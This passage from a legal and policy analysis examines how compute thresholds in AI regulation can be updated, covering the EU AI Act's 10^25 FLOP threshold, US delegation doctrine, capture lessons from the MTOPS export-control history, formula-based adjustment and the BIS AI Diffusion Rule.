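The Commission has been slow to use the power. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 on a possible update, and France and Germany pressed for a higher figure. It set out its priorities for AI in February 2026, but by April it had still not committed to a change. In August it gained the authority to enforce the duties of developers above the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have amended it since.

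Article 51(3) sets no deadline, which makes delay easy. Sweden could sue the Commission over hormone-disrupting chemicals because the law on those chemicals set a deadline. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to persuade a court that a change had become "necessary". The Commission also has political reasons to wait, since any change would draw complaints. Critics could accuse it of releasing powerful models from safety duties if it raised the figure, and European developers would object to the cost if it lowered the figure.

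The Commission's power to change the measure itself is less clear. The Commission may amend the thresholds, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the list of criteria for designating individual models. It could probably use these powers to give more weight to test results or inference compute. It is doubtful whether it could replace the compute presumption with a user count, because the legislature chose that presumption and Article 51(3) refers to amending its threshold. Drafters of similar laws could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether officials may replace the measure.

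### How much a legislature may hand over

The EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. The EU's Court of Justice treats political choices, and powers that seriously affect people's rights, as essential. In 2012 it annulled rules on patrols at Europe's sea borders because they gave border guards powers that only the legislature could grant. The Commission could very likely raise the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lawfully, since the Act expressly allows it to amend the figure. A threshold so high that it covered no model would be much harder to defend, because it would cancel duties that the legislature had decided to impose.

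American courts ask whether Congress has given an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the FCC decides how much. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount. Six justices disagreed, because the law specified whom the FCC should help and with what kinds of service. The law also described universal service as "an evolving level" that the FCC should update as technology advances.

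Congress could therefore almost certainly let an agency adjust a compute threshold if it explained what the threshold was for. For example, Congress could tell the agency to cover models that might help people carry out mass-casualty attacks, and list the evidence to consider. A vague instruction to regulate "dangerous AI" would carry more legal risk, because the three dissenting justices in the 2025 case would have set stricter limits.

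*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) matters more for how a law is worded. Herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. But the Court accepted that Congress may explicitly give an agency discretion. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

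An agency needs explicit power to update a law's technical definitions. Suppose a law applied to models above 10^26 operations of "training compute" and had no provision for changing the definition. If the agency announced that the phrase now included computation used after release, a court would owe that reading no deference. The replacement of MTOPS in 2006 would face the same difficulty if someone challenged it today, because the President adopted a new formula under a power to set a new "level".

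### Capture and accountability

The MTOPS record strongly supports the fear that an agency will serve the industry it regulates. At a May 2000 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), a GAO official explained that the government set limits according to what manufacturers said they would soon produce. Senator Fred Thompson called this "a self-fulfilling prophecy". If a company planned to mass-produce a faster computer, the government treated the plan as evidence that nobody could control such computers.

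Dan Hoydysh, speaking for the computer industry, answered that exports paid for the research that kept American computers ahead, a lead the armed forces also needed. Four of the ten largest server makers were foreign, so strict limits could let foreign companies take the market. This is a serious argument for considering industry's evidence, but it does not explain why the government failed to check that evidence. GAO was able to check it in 2002 by contacting ten companies.

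Legislators are also open to lobbying, so keeping the decision with them would not remove the problem. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold partly to help their own companies, and they would have pressed for it just as hard in negotiations over a new law. Delegation can make the pressure easier to see if the agency has to publish its evidence. But publication alone achieved little in the case of MTOPS. GAO criticised the government's reasons in 1998 and again in 2000, and each time the president raised the limit within a year. By August 2002, when GAO criticised the rise to 190,000, the new limit was already in force. GAO could only make recommendations, but a stronger law could have delayed each rise until an independent body confirmed that companies were actually selling the machines in large numbers.

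Some people object to delegation even when the agency is honest and competent, because voters can't remove its officials. The usual reply is that the legislature can take the power back. This reply is more convincing in the EU than in the US, because either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress had 180 days, later 60, to respond to each MTOPS report, but a law blocking the change would normally have needed the signature of the president who had sent the report.

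The public may also get little chance to comment before a change. The 2000 computer rule took effect at once, because American law exempts military and foreign affairs from the usual consultation. The November 2026 chip rule did the same and invited comments for the following 60 days. It also made responsibility unclear, because BIS issues and enforces export controls, but BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Secrecy and speed are easier to defend when a warning would let buyers stockpile chips. That justification would not apply to a regulator that raised a compute threshold for domestic developers.

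### Adjustment by formula

Lawmakers could avoid relying on officials by writing a formula into the law, as American merger law does. Companies must tell regulators about mergers above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. The figure changes every year with the size of the economy and had reached $126.4 million by 2025. Nobody has to decide whether an update is necessary, and there is little to lobby about.

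The merger formula works because the government publishes reliable economic statistics and because dollars still measure the size of a deal. Training compute has no official statistic, so a formula for updating a compute threshold would have to rely on a forecast or on what developers report.

A threshold that rises according to a forecast can soon become too high. Suppose lawmakers had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and made it grow 4.6-fold a year. By September 2026 it would have reached 2.1 × 10^27, about four times the largest training run then publicly known. Unless companies had secretly trained much larger models, the law would have covered nobody. A formula based on actual training runs would avoid this error, but one company's huge model could then raise the threshold enough to release its rivals from the rule. The European Commission already receives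 some of the data for such a formula, because developers must notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP.

A similar test on MTOPS gives a better result. If the civilian limit of 7,000 had doubled every 18 months from January 1996, a common version of Moore's law, it would have reached about 35,000 in July 1999 and 121,000 in March 2002. The actual limits were 12,300 and 190,000. The formula would have relaxed the controls earlier but avoided the full 2002 increase, which GAO criticised most. It would also have kept raising the limit after clusters had made the measure nearly meaningless, and it would have removed the need for the reports in which auditors found the problems.

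BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of closed models' parameters, which developers keep private, if training had used at least 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, whose parameters anyone could download. Each time a developer released a stronger open model, the exemption would have grown without any action by officials.

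This was a cleverer way than the MTOPS method to decide what had become uncontrollable, because it relied on a model people could already download rather than a product a company planned to sell. Someone still had to judge which of two models was more powerful. The exemption could also loosen the controls but not tighten them, so a single reckless release would have freed every weaker closed model, including any with a dangerous ability that the open model lacked. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how often the exemption would have grown.
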